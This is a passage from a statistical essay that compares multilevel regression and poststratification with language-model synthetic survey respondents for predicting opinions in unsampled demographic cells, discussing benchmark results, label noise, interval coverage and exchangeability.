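| Multilevel model | 11.09 | 6.86 | 4.59 |
| Multilevel model with ordered ages and an interaction | 9.86 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Synthetic panel, corrected | 9.52 | 8.40 | 7.88 |
| Regression with a straight line for age | 12.13 | 10.04 | 9.02 |
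| Sample average for every cell | 13.70 | 12.48 | 12.09 |
| Shrinkage toward a common mean | 14.21 | 12.87 | 12.62 |
| Synthetic panel, uncorrected | 14.42 | 14.42 | 14.43 |

(The 6.1 and 4.2 are calculated from differences that Kim published.)

The uncorrected synthetic panel was less accurate than giving every cell the sample average, but the corrected panel had the lowest error in the table at 50 respondents. Its error was 1.56 points lower than the basic multilevel model's, but it was ahead in only 92.5% of the samples, too few to count as a win under the registered rule. Kim then built a stronger multilevel model, which treats neighbouring ages as similar and allows sex and age to interact. The panel's lead over this model was 0.34 points.

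Larger samples helped the multilevel model much more than they helped the panel. At 800 respondents, the basic model was ahead by 3.3 points. The correction can remove only errors that rise or fall steadily with age, and extra respondents do not reduce the other errors.

Reusing figures from an older survey gave a smaller error than any of these, at 3.67 points. That survey, the 2023 wave, had reached all fourteen cells. Anyone who has such a survey probably needs neither a language model nor a multilevel model.

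### Why an empty cell needs characteristics

Partial pooling is often described as shrinkage, which makes it sound as if pulling estimates toward an average were what fills an empty cell. Kim's results show otherwise, because one of the ten estimators shrinks without using any characteristics. It estimates a cell's share of users as

(y + κ × μ) / (n + κ)

where n is the number of respondents in the cell, y is the number of them who use the medium, μ is a mean common to all cells, and κ sets the strength of the pull.

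Shrinking a cell's estimate toward the common mean works well when the cell has respondents. With samples of 100, or about seven people per cell, direct estimation was off by 10.89 points, shrinkage toward the common mean by 7.52, and the multilevel model by 6.48. Shrinkage therefore achieved about three quarters of the multilevel model's improvement over direct estimation, even though it ignored age and sex. It did so by reducing noise in small samples, which helps whatever the cells have in common.

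In an empty cell, y and n are both zero and the formula gives μ, so the estimate is the same for teenage girls as for men over seventy. More respondents in other cells make μ more precise, but the error stays close to the typical distance between a cell and the average, which is about 12 points here.

The multilevel model estimates an empty cell as the intercept plus a sex effect and an age effect. Suppose that 40% of all respondents use a service, that 80% of women in their twenties do, and that men's logits are typically 0.2 higher than those of women the same age. For men in their twenties, the model adds 0.2 to the women's logit of 1.39, which gives 83%, whereas the common mean gives 40%. As the sample grows, the model estimates both effects more precisely, so its error falls until what remains comes mostly from the interaction between sex and age.

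A model also has to represent characteristics in a suitable form. The straight-line regression also included sex and age, but it assumed that use changes by the same amount from each age band to the next. With 800 respondents its error was still 9.02 points, about twice that of the multilevel model, which estimates a separate effect for each band.

Shrinkage still helps for cells that have respondents. Kim fitted the curve error = 57.7 × n^(−0.367) to the errors of direct estimation and used it to convert accuracy into an equivalent sample size. A multilevel model with 100 respondents was as accurate as direct estimation with about 384.

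Research on electoral geography supports this. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, in *Comparing Strategies for Estimating Constituency Opinion from National Survey Samples*, tested methods on British vote shares in 2010 and on attitudes to the European Union. They found that most of the improvement over direct estimation came from adding facts about the constituencies. Buttice and Highton (2013), as summarized in *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020), similarly found that MRP's success in American states depends mostly on how strongly such facts predict opinion, and on how much opinion varies between places compared with within them.

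How well a language model appears to perform can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. Kim's corrected panel beat shrinkage toward a common mean by four to five points at every sample size. A researcher who had used only that baseline would have concluded that synthetic respondents are clearly better than partial pooling for unseen groups.

### How far the Korean result carries

Kim's language models had only been prompted. The correction used real answers, but only to fit a straight line, whereas fine-tuning can adjust a model's answers in far more complicated ways. The tournament is strong evidence against replacing a multilevel model with a prompted panel, but weak evidence about the Singapore models. The panel was also at a disadvantage in the two teenage cells because it included nobody under nineteen.

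The test was fairly easy for a multilevel model. Kim removed one cell at a time, so people of the other sex at the same age could always be sampled, and men and women of the same age tend to use similar media. Kim says that removing a whole age band would be a harder test, which the study did not run.

Media use also varies more between groups than most values do. Tan and colleagues measured how much the answers of Singapore's groups differ on each subject. When their figures are weighted by the number of questions, two groups differ by an average of about 7% of the scale's length, or seven points on a yes-or-no question. Part of that gap is sampling noise. A typical Korean cell was twelve points from the overall average. Singapore therefore has less variation between groups to predict from age and religion, and a multilevel model would probably beat complete pooling by a smaller margin there.

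### Fine-tuning on students, Thuringians and the unemployed

Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) did fine-tune their models in *Learning from Convenience Samples*. They used interviews from the German Longitudinal Election Study, conducted after the 2017 federal election, to predict how each person had voted. The eight possible answers were six parties or party alliances, "small party" and not voting. The models received about a dozen facts about each person, including age, income, religiosity, views on immigration and party identification.

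The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They compared them with three standard methods for tabular data: logistic regression, random forests and CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. All the models were tested on the same cross-section of voters, but the training data came in four versions:

- a random four fifths of respondents
- only the students among them (8% of participants)
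- only residents of Thuringia, a state in eastern Germany (6%)
- only the unemployed (3%, or 43 people)

With random training data, the fine-tuned models only matched the tabular methods. Holtdirk and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning in that situation is not worth the much greater computation it requires.

With training data from a single group, the results depended on the group and on whether the models were told which party a person identified with. The next table compares the predicted and real vote shares. Each figure is the percentage of votes that would have to move to another option to make the two match, calculated from the average vote shares that Holtdirk and colleagues published:

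| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, party known | CatBoost, party known | Llama-3.1-8B, party unknown | CatBoost, party unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Students | 6 | 35 | 18 | 36 |
| Thuringia | 8 | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| Unemployed | 26 | 30 | 44 | 31 |

After training on students alone, the language model predicted the whole electorate about as well as it did after training on a random sample. But CatBoost, when trained on students, predicted that 31% of the electorate had not voted, when the true figure was 14.5%, because non-voters were overrepresented among the students.

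Party identification explains much of this. A language model can predict from its pretraining that someone who identifies with the Social Democrats will vote for them. CatBoost has to learn this from examples, and a small sample of students may contain hardly any supporters of some parties. Without party identification, the language model kept a clear lead only in the student version. Its vote shares were worse than CatBoost's in the other two, though it still predicted individual votes better than the tabular methods in the Thuringian version. With only 43 unemployed people to learn from, no fine-tuned model improved on prompting, and GPT-4o did best without any fine-tuning.

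This study is a better guide to fine-tuning than Kim's, but it tests something different from the Singapore experiment. A sample of students contains no retired people or full-time employees, whereas Singapore's training data included every age group and every religion. A multilevel model would have struggled with the student sample too, since nobody can estimate the effect of being retired from students alone. Of the four versions, the random sample is closest to the Singapore experiment, and in that version the language models had no advantage. Singapore's personas also contain nothing as revealing as party identification, except perhaps religion on questions about faith.

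### The missing comparison in Singapore

No published study appears to have fitted a multilevel model to the Singapore cells. Tan and colleagues compared language models only with one another. The closest work that Kim cites is a 2026 working paper by Gordon and colleagues, who applied the same MRP procedure to simulated respondents and to 996 real ones. They estimated national opinion and did not test unseen cells.

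The survey data are available to researchers, so the comparison would not need any new interviews. For each question, a statistician could give every answer option k a score:

score(k) = intercept(k) + sex effect(k) + age effect(k) + ethnicity effect(k) + religion effect(k)

The probability of an option is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. *Multivariate MRP* uses this form, called multinomial, with a separate effect for each group and answer option. Its drawback is that a ten-point question needs 180 effects, compared with 18 in an ordered model. But an ordered model moves a whole group along the scale in one direction, so it would fit poorly if, say, older Muslims were drawn to both ends of the death penalty scale. The statistician could fit both and keep whichever better predicts the answers of respondents set aside from the training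 data.

Two refinements are worth testing in the same way. The first is treating neighbouring age groups as similar, which was part of the change that reduced Kim's error on unseen cells. The second is including interactions between pairs of characteristics, which may also help, although adding more of them does not always improve the model. *Fast and Accurate Estimation of Non-Nested Binomial Hierarchical Models Using Variational Inference* (2020) reanalysed a well-known MRP study of American voters and found that a model of intermediate complexity was preferable to the one used in the original study.

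Deciding which answers the multilevel model may use is harder. The fine-tuned models were trained only on modal answers, which the held-out respondents had helped determine. A multilevel model fitted to everyone outside the cell would have more detail about each respondent but no information from the cell. Two separate runs would deal with these differences.

The statistician fits the multilevel model to the same labels the language models trained on, the 50 modal answers per question, and treats each answer as one observation. The result can be compared directly with the published scores, such as Sailor2's 72.0%. The estimates would be unreliable for combinations of ethnicity and religion. If Malays and Muslims both score one point below average on some option, the model may put Malay Muslims two points below, although the two effects are largely the same.

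The researchers first remove a cell's respondents from the survey. They fit the multilevel model to the remaining individual answers, then recalculate the training labels from the same people and fine-tune the language model again. Training the language model on full answer distributions, as Suh and colleagues did, would give it information closer to what the multilevel model receives.

Removing one cell at a time would mean 48 rounds of fine-tuning for each language model, but several cells can be removed together if no two share an age group or a religion. Six rounds are enough for all 27 combinations of age and religion, and another six for the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity. Those 40 cells supply 83% of the test items. Most combinations of ethnicity and religion are unsuitable for this run because removing one would remove almost an entire margin.

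Fitting the multilevel model takes little computation compared with running the language model. Kim's main run fitted 2,560 batches of 200 samples each, although those models were simpler. The software released with *Multivariate MRP* uses a fast approximation designed for multinomial models with many effects.

### From probabilities to a score

A model with four characteristics makes several predictions for Muslims aged 55 to 64, one for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The statistician has to average the probabilities first and choose the most likely option afterwards. Suppose that 80% of the cell is Malay and 20% Indian, with these predictions for a question with three options:

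| Group | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Indian | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Whole cell | 36% | 40% | 24% |

The most common answer among Malays is option 1, but for the cell as a whole it is option 2.

The weights should be the numbers of survey respondents, because Tan and colleagues' labels count every respondent once. A regulator who cares about the population would need census counts instead. If the census publishes only separate totals for each characteristic, the method in *Bounding MrP* gives the smallest interval that contains every estimate consistent with those totals. The intervals were narrow enough to be informative in the paper's two applications.

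The multilevel model should give one answer per item and use it for both accuracy and NMAE, as the language models did. Otherwise it could choose the most likely option for accuracy and a safer one near the middle of the scale for NMAE.

The researchers would then have scores for complete pooling, the multilevel model and the fine-tuned language model on the same cells. Suppose these were 68%, 73% and 72%. The multilevel model would gain five points over complete pooling by using the groups' characteristics, and the language model would gain four, so it would not improve on the regression. If the language model scored 78% instead, it would be using information about these groups that the regression could not get from the survey, and the researchers could check which questions accounted for the extra five points. To judge whether such gaps are real, they should repeat the comparison on resampled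 respondents as well as resampled test items.

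## Working out the best accuracy possible on an unseen cell

No predictor is likely to reach 100% accuracy on held-out cells, because the survey's result for a small cell is often wrong. If a multilevel model scores 73% and a language model scores 72%, researchers need to know how much of the remaining error is avoidable before they can judge how much a language model could add.

### Three sources of error

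Researchers score a prediction against a label, which is the survey's figure for the held-out cell. For a multilevel model, the gap between them has three parts:

label − prediction = effect error + cell deviation + label noise

Effect error is the error in the estimated intercept and effects. Cell deviation is the interaction that the model sets to zero. Label noise is the sampling error from interviewing only a few of the cell's members. If the three are independent, their variances add.

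In the invented example of the older Muslims, the model predicted that 21% agree, the effects had a standard error of 0.15 and cells deviated by 0.3, both on the logit scale. Multiplying by p × (1 − p), which is 0.166 here, converts a small change in the logit into a change in the share. These are the typical sizes (standard deviations) in percentage points:

| Source of error | Calculation | 35 people behind the label | 300 people behind the label |
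|---|---|---|---|
| Effect error | 0.15 × 0.166 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cell deviation | 0.3 × 0.166 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Label noise | √(0.166 / n) | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| All three | Square root of the summed squares | 8.9 | 6.0 |

With 35 respondents, label noise makes up 60% of the variance. Someone who knew exactly what share of older Muslims agree would still miss the label by about 7 points, while the multilevel model misses it by 9. A larger survey of other groups would reduce only the effect error, which is already the smallest part.

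Label noise mattered much less in Kim's Korean tournament, where the full survey averaged 620 people per cell, so the noise in a typical cell was no more than about two points. With 800 respondents, the better multilevel model still missed held-out cells by 4.2 points, so most of its error did not come from label noise.

### When the label is the most common answer

Tan and colleagues used modal answers as labels, and sampling noise can change those completely. Suppose 45% of a cell's members prefer one option and 35% prefer another. In a sample of n people, the expected lead is 0.10 × n people, with a standard deviation of

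√(n × (0.45 + 0.35 − 0.10²))

In a sample of 35 people, the expected lead is 3.5 people and the standard deviation is 5.3, so the wrong option comes first about 25% of the time, counting a tie as half a mistake. In a sample of 300, the expected lead is 30, the standard deviation is 15, and the wrong option comes first about 3% of the time.

The next table gives the chance of a wrong label for other leads, when the top two options together have 80% of the cell:

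| True lead | 35 respondents | 100 respondents | 300 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 37% | 29% | 17% |
| 10 points | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| 20 points | 9% | 1% | Almost 0% |

Of the 48 Singapore test cells, 20 have between 31 and 51 respondents, whereas no training group has fewer than 54. The median is about 68 respondents for the test cells and 186 for the training groups. On the question about governments collecting information, 45% of the whole sample chose the most popular option and 33% the next. In a cell of 35 people drawn from a group with the same opinions, the less popular of these two options would come first about 21% of the time.

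Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between predictors. If a question has two options and a random quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that is 10 points more accurate than another on the correct labels will score only 5 points higher. A tie between a language model and a multilevel model is therefore weaker evidence of equal ability in small cells, where more labels are wrong, than in large ones.

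### Why the stability check does not solve this

Tan and colleagues considered whether their small groups had unreliable labels. For each group and question, they calculated the mode margin, the gap between the shares choosing the most popular option and the next most popular. Across 22,837 group-question pairs, the correlation between this margin and group size was −0.007, indistinguishable from zero. They took this to mean that label reliability does not depend on sample size and that the disagreement between groups is not an artefact of small samples.

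A label's reliability depends on both the margin and the number of respondents. A 10-point lead is much more reliable among 300 people than among 35. A cell of 35 would need a lead about three times as large (the square root of 300/35) for its label to be equally reliable. Small cells did not have larger leads in the check, so their labels must be less reliable.

The observed margin is also a poor measure of stability, because noise inflates it. If two options are tied at 40% each, one will lead by an average of 12 points in a sample of 35, but by only 4 in a sample of 300. A small cell can therefore appear to have a clear favourite when it has none.

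The correlation also pools all the questions, and leads vary so much between questions that this variation could hide a relation with group size. The check also seems to include the 20 questions that the team had excluded from the experiment, because it covers 1,960 more pairs than the dataset, which is exactly 98 groups times 20 questions.

One could check this directly by resampling each cell's respondents with replacement and counting how often the most common answer changes. The count would still be somewhat too low, because resampling treats the top answer's inflated lead in the sample as its true lead.

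### Measuring the noise in other surveys

Suh and colleagues resampled respondents in this way and estimated an average minimum distance of 0.031, but the minimum varied widely between groups. It was 0.012 for white respondents and 0.089 for Muslims, who made up 0.7% of the people in one of the surveys. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.097 for white respondents and 0.159 for Muslims. Even a perfect prediction for Muslims would therefore have scored almost as badly as this model's prediction for white respondents.

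*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) therefore calculates a separate minimum error for each cell from its size and how much its answers vary. According to the paper, small cells would otherwise look harder to predict than they are, as would cells defined by more characteristics, which tend to be smaller. To check the formula, the paper randomly splits each cell's respondents in half and compares the two halves' answers. The halves differ from each other about twice as much as the full sample differs from the truth, so the difference between them overstates the full sample's error. The paper only splits cells with at least 40 respondents, a rule that would exclude nine of the Singapore test cells.

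Noise also distorts measures of how much groups differ. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), sampling noise made up about a fifth of the variance between societies in the surveyed averages, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.90 with those averages. The noise makes societies appear more different than they are, so an accurate model would seem to show too little variation. The paper corrects for this by splitting the respondents in half and counting only the differences that appear in both halves.

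Researchers can also remove the noise and express accuracy as a number of interviews. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures a prediction by how many members of the group researchers would have to interview to be as accurate. Using the overall result as the prediction for each of 20 groups in the General Social Survey was worth 36 respondents. For supporters of different political parties in newer polls, it was worth only 11. Three small language models that were shown the overall result made predictions for the party groups worth 3 to 9 respondents, which was less accurate than repeating that result.

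### Which predictors the limits apply to

Label noise limits every predictor that has no information about the particular people interviewed, even one based on the opinions of the whole population. The cell deviation limits only predictors that, like a multilevel model, represent a cell purely by the characteristics in the model. More data about other Muslims and other older people can't show what is peculiar to older Muslims.

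For modal answers, suppose the characteristics predict that 45% of a cell prefer one option and 35% another. Suppose also that the logarithm of the ratio between these two shares deviates from its prediction by 0.3 in a typical cell. Ignoring the less popular options, the highest expected accuracy is:

| What the predictor knows | 35 respondents | 300 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The cell's characteristics, with their effects known exactly | 70% | 78% |
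| The cell's true modal answer | 76% | 90% |

A pretrained language model could exceed the limit in the upper row, because its general training text may have included something specific about older Muslims in Singapore. If it scored 74% on many items like this with 35 respondents each, it would have beaten the best possible predictor that uses only the characteristics, which would be evidence that it had information specific to those cells. A score below 70% would not show that it lacked such information, since other mistakes could have cancelled out the benefit.

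Researchers would first have to rule out some other explanations. The training and test labels in the Singapore experiment share respondents, so a fine-tuned model could reproduce some of the label noise and match the test labels more closely than a predictor that gave the true answers.

The limit also depends on the multilevel model used to calculate it. For example, if that model ignored the order of the age groups, some of what it treats as deviation would be predictable from age. A language model could then beat the limit without any information specific to the cell.

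Chance is another possibility. On a single question, accuracy across the 27 combinations of age and religion has a standard error of about nine points, which is larger than the six-point gap between the two predictors in small cells. Researchers would need many questions to detect specific knowledge, and answers to related questions are not fully independent evidence.

Larger cells make a better test because they widen the gap to 12 points. But in Singapore, holding out a large cell often leaves few people for estimating a margin's effect. For instance, holding out Chinese people aged 45 to 54 would leave only 81 people in that age group.

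### How much the predictors explain

The cell deviation is small only if the characteristics in the model explain most of the differences between groups, and how much they explain varies greatly by subject. The best evidence is a study of American states, *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?* (Buttice and Highton, 2013). Buttice and Highton took 89 policy questions that at least 25,000 people had answered and treated the full survey results as the truth. For each question, they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people and used MRP to estimate opinion in every state.

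The model included each person's age, education, sex and ethnicity, along with the state's presidential vote and its share of religious conservatives. The average correlation between the estimates and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 on one question to 0.91 on another, with a median of 0.56. On 33 of the 89 questions, the average correlation was below 0.50.

MRP did well on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.51 on the other questions. Presidential vote and religious conservatism explained an average of 63% of the differences between states on these cultural issues, and 31% on the rest. A predictor that knows states only through such facts can have a correlation no higher than the square root of the share they explain. That gives limits of about 0.79 and 0.56, close to what MRP achieved. (It could slightly exceed the limit because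 it also had some respondents from most states.)

The state estimates depended little on how well personal characteristics predicted individual opinions. States contain broadly similar mixtures of people, so personal characteristics can explain only part of how states differ. Age or religion could still be a good predictor for single cells.

Buttice and Highton then simulated opinion in order to vary one condition at a time. These are the average correlations with the simulated truth:

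| Differences between states explained by the state predictor | States differ little | States differ a lot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 82% | 0.66 | 0.87 |

When states differ a lot, even a few respondents per state help tell them apart, which partly makes up for a weak predictor. An unseen cell has no respondents, so its estimate depends much more on how strong the predictors are.

Doubling the samples to 3,000 people made hardly any difference, but increasing them to 10,000 raised the average correlation on the 89 real questions from 0.58 to 0.75.

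In a summary that Gelman (2013) published online, Buttice and Highton write that it is hard to judge the quality of MRP estimates from a single national sample when the true values are unknown. A regulator who needs figures for a group that nobody has interviewed faces this problem. Tests on held-out cells can show how large the errors usually are on similar questions, but not how large the error is for that group.

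### Why more data made the intervals less reliable

A multilevel model gives an interval with each estimate, and a 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Kim checked this for all eight media items in the Korean survey. With no cells held out, the multilevel model's intervals contained the full survey's figure 85.8% of the time when the sample had 50 people, but only 81.9% when it had 800. This percentage also fell with larger samples when Kim held out cells.

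Kim explains that more data narrows the interval but does not remove the bias from a wrong model. Suppose an estimate is always three points too high. If its standard error is six points, a 95% interval contains the true value 92% of the time. With a standard error of three points, this falls to 83%, and with 1.5 points, to 48%. The estimate has become more accurate, but the interval does not account for the bias, which is now larger than the standard error.

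Omitting the cell deviation would produce this result. Kim's main model added a sex effect to an age effect with no interaction, so its intervals accounted only for error in those two effects. Kim's simpler estimator, which shrinks every cell toward a common mean, does allow each cell its own deviation. Its coverage was worst in the smallest samples, which fits this explanation.

Kim does not claim to have found the cause, however, and there is at least one other possible explanation. The model estimated the raw share of respondents who used each medium, but Kim scored it against shares weighted to represent the population. The two differ by 2 points on average and by as much as 13, and a larger sample would not eliminate that difference either.

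Coverage was worst in the cells where almost everyone or almost no one used a medium. For the quarter of cells closest to 0% or 100%, intervals from samples of 100 people contained the survey's figure only 68% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% in the middle quarters. Partial pooling pulls the estimates for these cells toward those for more typical cells. The intervals also tend to be narrower there, so a mismatch of two points is more likely to put the survey's figure outside the interval than it would be near 50%.

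Buttice and Highton found similar problems in their simulations, where 90% intervals contained the true value between 79% and 91% of the time, depending on the conditions. Coverage was lowest in the condition with the most accurate estimates, where the correlation was 0.87. A researcher therefore can't infer from accurate estimates that the intervals are reliable.

For an unseen cell, the interval should include the deviation as well as the effect error. In the example of the older Muslims, this gave a range of 12% to 34% for the true share. A researcher who checks the interval against a label from 35 respondents should also add the label noise, which widens the range to roughly 6% to 40%. Otherwise, labels will fall outside even a correct interval too often.

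## Checking whether the cells are exchangeable

A multilevel model can estimate the opinion of older Muslims without any answers from them because it assumes that their deviation resembles the deviations of other cells. This assumption, called exchangeability, fails if something known in advance sets older Muslims apart. The estimate may then be wrong in a predictable direction, or its range may be too wide or too narrow.

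### What exchangeability means

Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the cells' deviations. They are exchangeable if shuffling the cells' labels leaves the probability of any set of values unchanged:

p(d₁ = a, d₂ = b, …) = p(d₁ = b, d₂ = a, …)

and likewise for every other reordering. A statistician who accepts this considers deviations of +0.3 for older Muslims and −0.2 for young Buddhists exactly as likely as the reverse. The judgement comes before looking at the answers, and it concerns only what remains after the age and religion effects.

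Exchangeable cells can still have very different opinions. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a blog post, quotes a 1972 objection from the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who doubted that exchangeable priors were realistic for schools because records showed that schools differ widely. According to the post, Kempthorne had mistaken "exchangeable" for "identical".

A theorem by Bruno de Finetti connects this judgement to the multilevel model. *Hierarchical models*, a set of lecture notes from Helsinki, uses it to justify such models. If a sequence of quantities is exchangeable however far it continues, they behave like independent draws from one distribution whose parameters are unknown. In MRP, that distribution is the normal distribution with standard deviation τ. (Its normal shape is an extra assumption.)

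Exchangeable deviations all have the same expected value, since otherwise a cell's label would help predict its deviation. The intercept and the effects absorb whatever the cells have in common, so this expected value is zero, and the model predicts a deviation of zero for an empty cell. Answers from other cells show how large deviations usually are, but not whether the empty cell lies above or below the sum of its effects.

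If cells combining old age with a minority religion lay 0.4 below that sum on average, the labels would help predict a cell's deviation from the sum, and zero would no longer be the best prediction. In the example of the older Muslims, the true logit would centre on −1.7 instead of −1.3, or 15% instead of 21%. The range of 13% to 33%, which should contain the truth 95% of the time, would contain it only 73% of the time.

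A statistician can look for such patterns among cells that have respondents by shuffling the labels. For example, one could correlate the estimated deviations of Singapore's 27 larger combinations of age and religion with some known fact about each cell, then shuffle the deviations a thousand times and count how often they give a correlation at least as strong. With 27 cells, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to stand out from chance, so the test will detect only strong patterns when applied to a single question. It also can't include the empty cell, which has no estimated deviation.

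### Interactions that follow a pattern

Interactions violate exchangeability if they follow a pattern, as several do in United States voting. Large interactions don't violate it if they are unpredictable. They make τ large, so the model gives empty cells a suitably wide range.

In *Voting patterns in 2016*, Trangucci, Ali and colleagues (2018) analysed polls taken before the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. They found that the gap between men's and women's votes in 2016 grew with age. In most states, the gap was also larger among people with the least and the most education than among those in between. A model with one sex effect and one age effect assumes the same gap, on the logit scale, at every age.

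Suppose the gap is 0.1 in the youngest of six age groups and rises by 0.1 per group, to 0.6 in the oldest. If the survey has no women in the oldest group, the additive model estimates the gap from the other five groups, where it averages 0.3. Its prediction for the oldest women is off by 0.3, or about seven percentage points if opinion is evenly divided. A model that lets the gap change steadily with age predicts the correct gap of 0.6.

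Income and geography interact too. Gelman (2014) notes that in American elections, richer voters tend to favour Republicans, but richer states tend to favour Democrats. Multilevel models showed that the difference between rich and poor voters is large in poor states and small in rich ones. A state's average income therefore helps predict the deviation of its rich voters, even if no poll has reached them.

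Ghitza and Gelman (2013), in *Deep Interactions with MRP*, built such patterns into the method. They estimated turnout and vote choice in 2004 and 2008 for groups defined by several demographic and geographic characteristics at once. Their model included more interactions than earlier MRP models and allowed nonlinear effects. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Deep Interactions with MRP*, lists one replication attempt, by Lei and colleagues in 2017, which found the same general pattern of income and voting but some differences in particular states. Patterns shared by many cells thus seem more reliable than the details of any one cell.

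*Reevaluating machine learning for MRP* warns that leaving out important interactions can make a multilevel model less accurate. It argues that a fair test of MRP has to include many interactions that might matter, and finds that multilevel models with these interactions perform about as well as machine learning. The same standard should apply when researchers compare MRP with a language model.

Adding interactions to the model helps some empty cells much more than others. If a survey has no Muslim women aged 55 to 64, it may still have Muslim men of that age, Muslim women of other ages and other women of that age. The model can estimate the three two-way interactions from these groups, which leaves only the three-way interaction unknown. If the survey has no Muslims of either sex aged 55 to 64, the missing term is the two-way interaction between age and religion. Adding unpatterned age-by-religion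 interactions then leaves the prediction close to the sum of the age and religion effects, and only a pattern that the cell shares with other cells can move it away from that sum.

### Measuring what additive effects leave out

Epidemiologists measure the size of interactions with a procedure called MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. They first fit a model that has an effect for each cell but no effects for the separate characteristics, and record the variance between cells. They then add effects for the characteristics, and the between-cell variance that remains is an estimate of τ².

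Suppose the variance between cells is 0.36 in the first model and 0.09 in the second. The additive effects then explain (0.36 − 0.09) / 0.36, or 75%, of the variance, and τ is √0.09, or 0.3, as in the example of the older Muslims.

The procedure also compares the variance between cells with the variance within them. In a logistic model, the variance within a cell is fixed at about 3.29, so a variance of 0.36 between cells is 0.36 / (0.36 + 3.29), or 10%, of the total. Someone's cell is therefore a weak predictor of their answer, even when the cells' averages differ clearly.

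The percentage of variance explained can be misleading on its own. If additive effects explain 90% of a variance of 1, the remaining deviations have a standard deviation of 0.32. If they explain 50% of a variance of 0.1, the remaining deviations have a standard deviation of 0.22. An empty cell is easier to predict in the second case, although the additive effects explain a smaller share of the variance. MAIHDA measures only the size of the deviations, so a statistician still has to check them for patterns.

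Most published uses of MAIHDA concern health, where additive effects have often explained most of the variance between cells. That is encouraging for MRP, but the same may not hold for values. Researchers could run the same two models on each of the 214 Singapore questions.

### When additive effects give the wrong modal answer

A modest interaction can reverse a prediction. In this invented example, the survey has respondents in three cells and none in the fourth. The additive model does not use the last column, which gives the share of each group that attends religious services weekly.

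| Cell | Agree | Logit | Attend weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger non-Muslims | 70% | 0.85 | 20% |
| Older non-Muslims | 60% | 0.41 | 40% |
| Younger Muslims | 58% | 0.32 | 44% |
| Older Muslims (true value, no respondents) | 56% | 0.24 | 47% |

Among non-Muslims, being older lowers the logit by 0.44. Applying the same change to younger Muslims gives older Muslims a predicted logit of 0.32 − 0.44 = −0.12, or 47% agreement. The additive model therefore predicts that most older Muslims disagree, but 56% agree. Complete pooling would predict "agree" for every cell, which is correct for older Muslims.

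Being older and being Muslim both lower agreement here because both are associated with more religious practice. Older non-Muslims attend services much more than younger ones, but younger Muslims already attend often, so age adds little among Muslims. The additive model therefore counts the influence of religious practice twice. A model based on attendance, logit = 1.29 − 2.21 × (share attending), fits the three observed cells and predicts 56% agreement among older Muslims.

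The deviation is 0.36, only slightly larger than a typical one if τ is 0.3. It changes the modal answer because the prediction was close to 50%. If the model had predicted 21%, the same deviation would have raised the figure to 28%, and the modal answer would still have been "disagree".

Modal answers can also suggest an interaction where none exists. When Tan and colleagues compared groups by sex and age on how much they worried about a war involving Singapore, the modal answer was "very much" for women aged 35 and over and "not much" for everyone else. This looks as if age matters only for women, but additive effects could produce the same pattern. Suppose the logit of "very much" against "not much" is −0.8 for younger men, and being a woman and being 35 or over each add 0.5. The logit is then −0.3 for older men and younger women, and +0.2 for older women, so only older women are more likely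 to answer "very much" than "not much". A check for interactions therefore needs the full answer distributions.

### Cells left out because they are small

Tan and colleagues excluded cells with fewer than 30 respondents. This avoids scoring models against very noisy labels, but it leaves the smallest minorities out of the result. The scored cells contain 86.3% of respondents for age crossed with religion, 92.5% for age with ethnicity and 95.0% for ethnicity with religion.

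The losses are uneven. According to the published counts, 276 respondents fall outside the scored combinations of age and religion, including 126 Catholics and 74 Hindus. These two religions make up 12% of the sample but 72% of the people left out. No age group had as many as 30 Catholics, and the number of Hindus reached 30 only among people aged 35 to 44. Among combinations of ethnicity and religion, the filter removed 15 Indian Protestants, 14 Indian Catholics, 10 Indians without a religion and the Chinese Muslims. The 37 respondents who were not Chinese, Malay or Indian do not appear in any ethnic group.

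The filter also drops individual questions from a cell. The cell of people aged 55 to 64 with a religion classed as "other" has 32 respondents, so three missing answers are enough to drop a question. This cell lost 35 of the 214 questions. If people in a small group avoid the questions on which their views are unusual, the filter removes those questions from the test.

Whether a cell is missing from a survey can be related to its members' opinions. Some combinations of characteristics are rare because few people grow up in them, and those who join by conversion or marriage may differ from others who share either characteristic. Other cells are small because their members refuse interviews, perhaps out of a distrust that also affects their answers. In both cases, the deviations of large cells are a poor guide to those of small cells. If the standard deviation τ of these deviations is 0.3 among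 large cells but 0.6 among small ones, a 95% range based on the large cells will contain the truth for only 67% of the small ones.

If deviations grow, or lean in one direction, as cells get smaller, that suggests the cells are not exchangeable. Sampling noise also grows as cells shrink, so a statistician has to subtract it first. A multilevel model can use small cells without relying on any one of them, so the statistician can fit it to all 2,012 respondents and let τ depend on each group's size in the population.

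This takes a lot of data. With 15 cells of 20 people each, noise alone scatters the logits by about 0.46. The total scatter would be about 0.55 if τ were 0.3 and 0.75 if τ were 0.6, a difference that is barely detectable with 15 cells and one question but could be detected using many questions together. If people are missing because they refused, however, even a better model of the respondents may not help, and researchers need follow-up interviews or another source of data.

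### Levels that have an order

The basic model treats age groups as unordered. If a survey has no one aged 55 to 64, that group gets an age effect of zero, whatever people in the neighbouring age groups think. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* replaces this assumption with priors that link each age group to the one before it.

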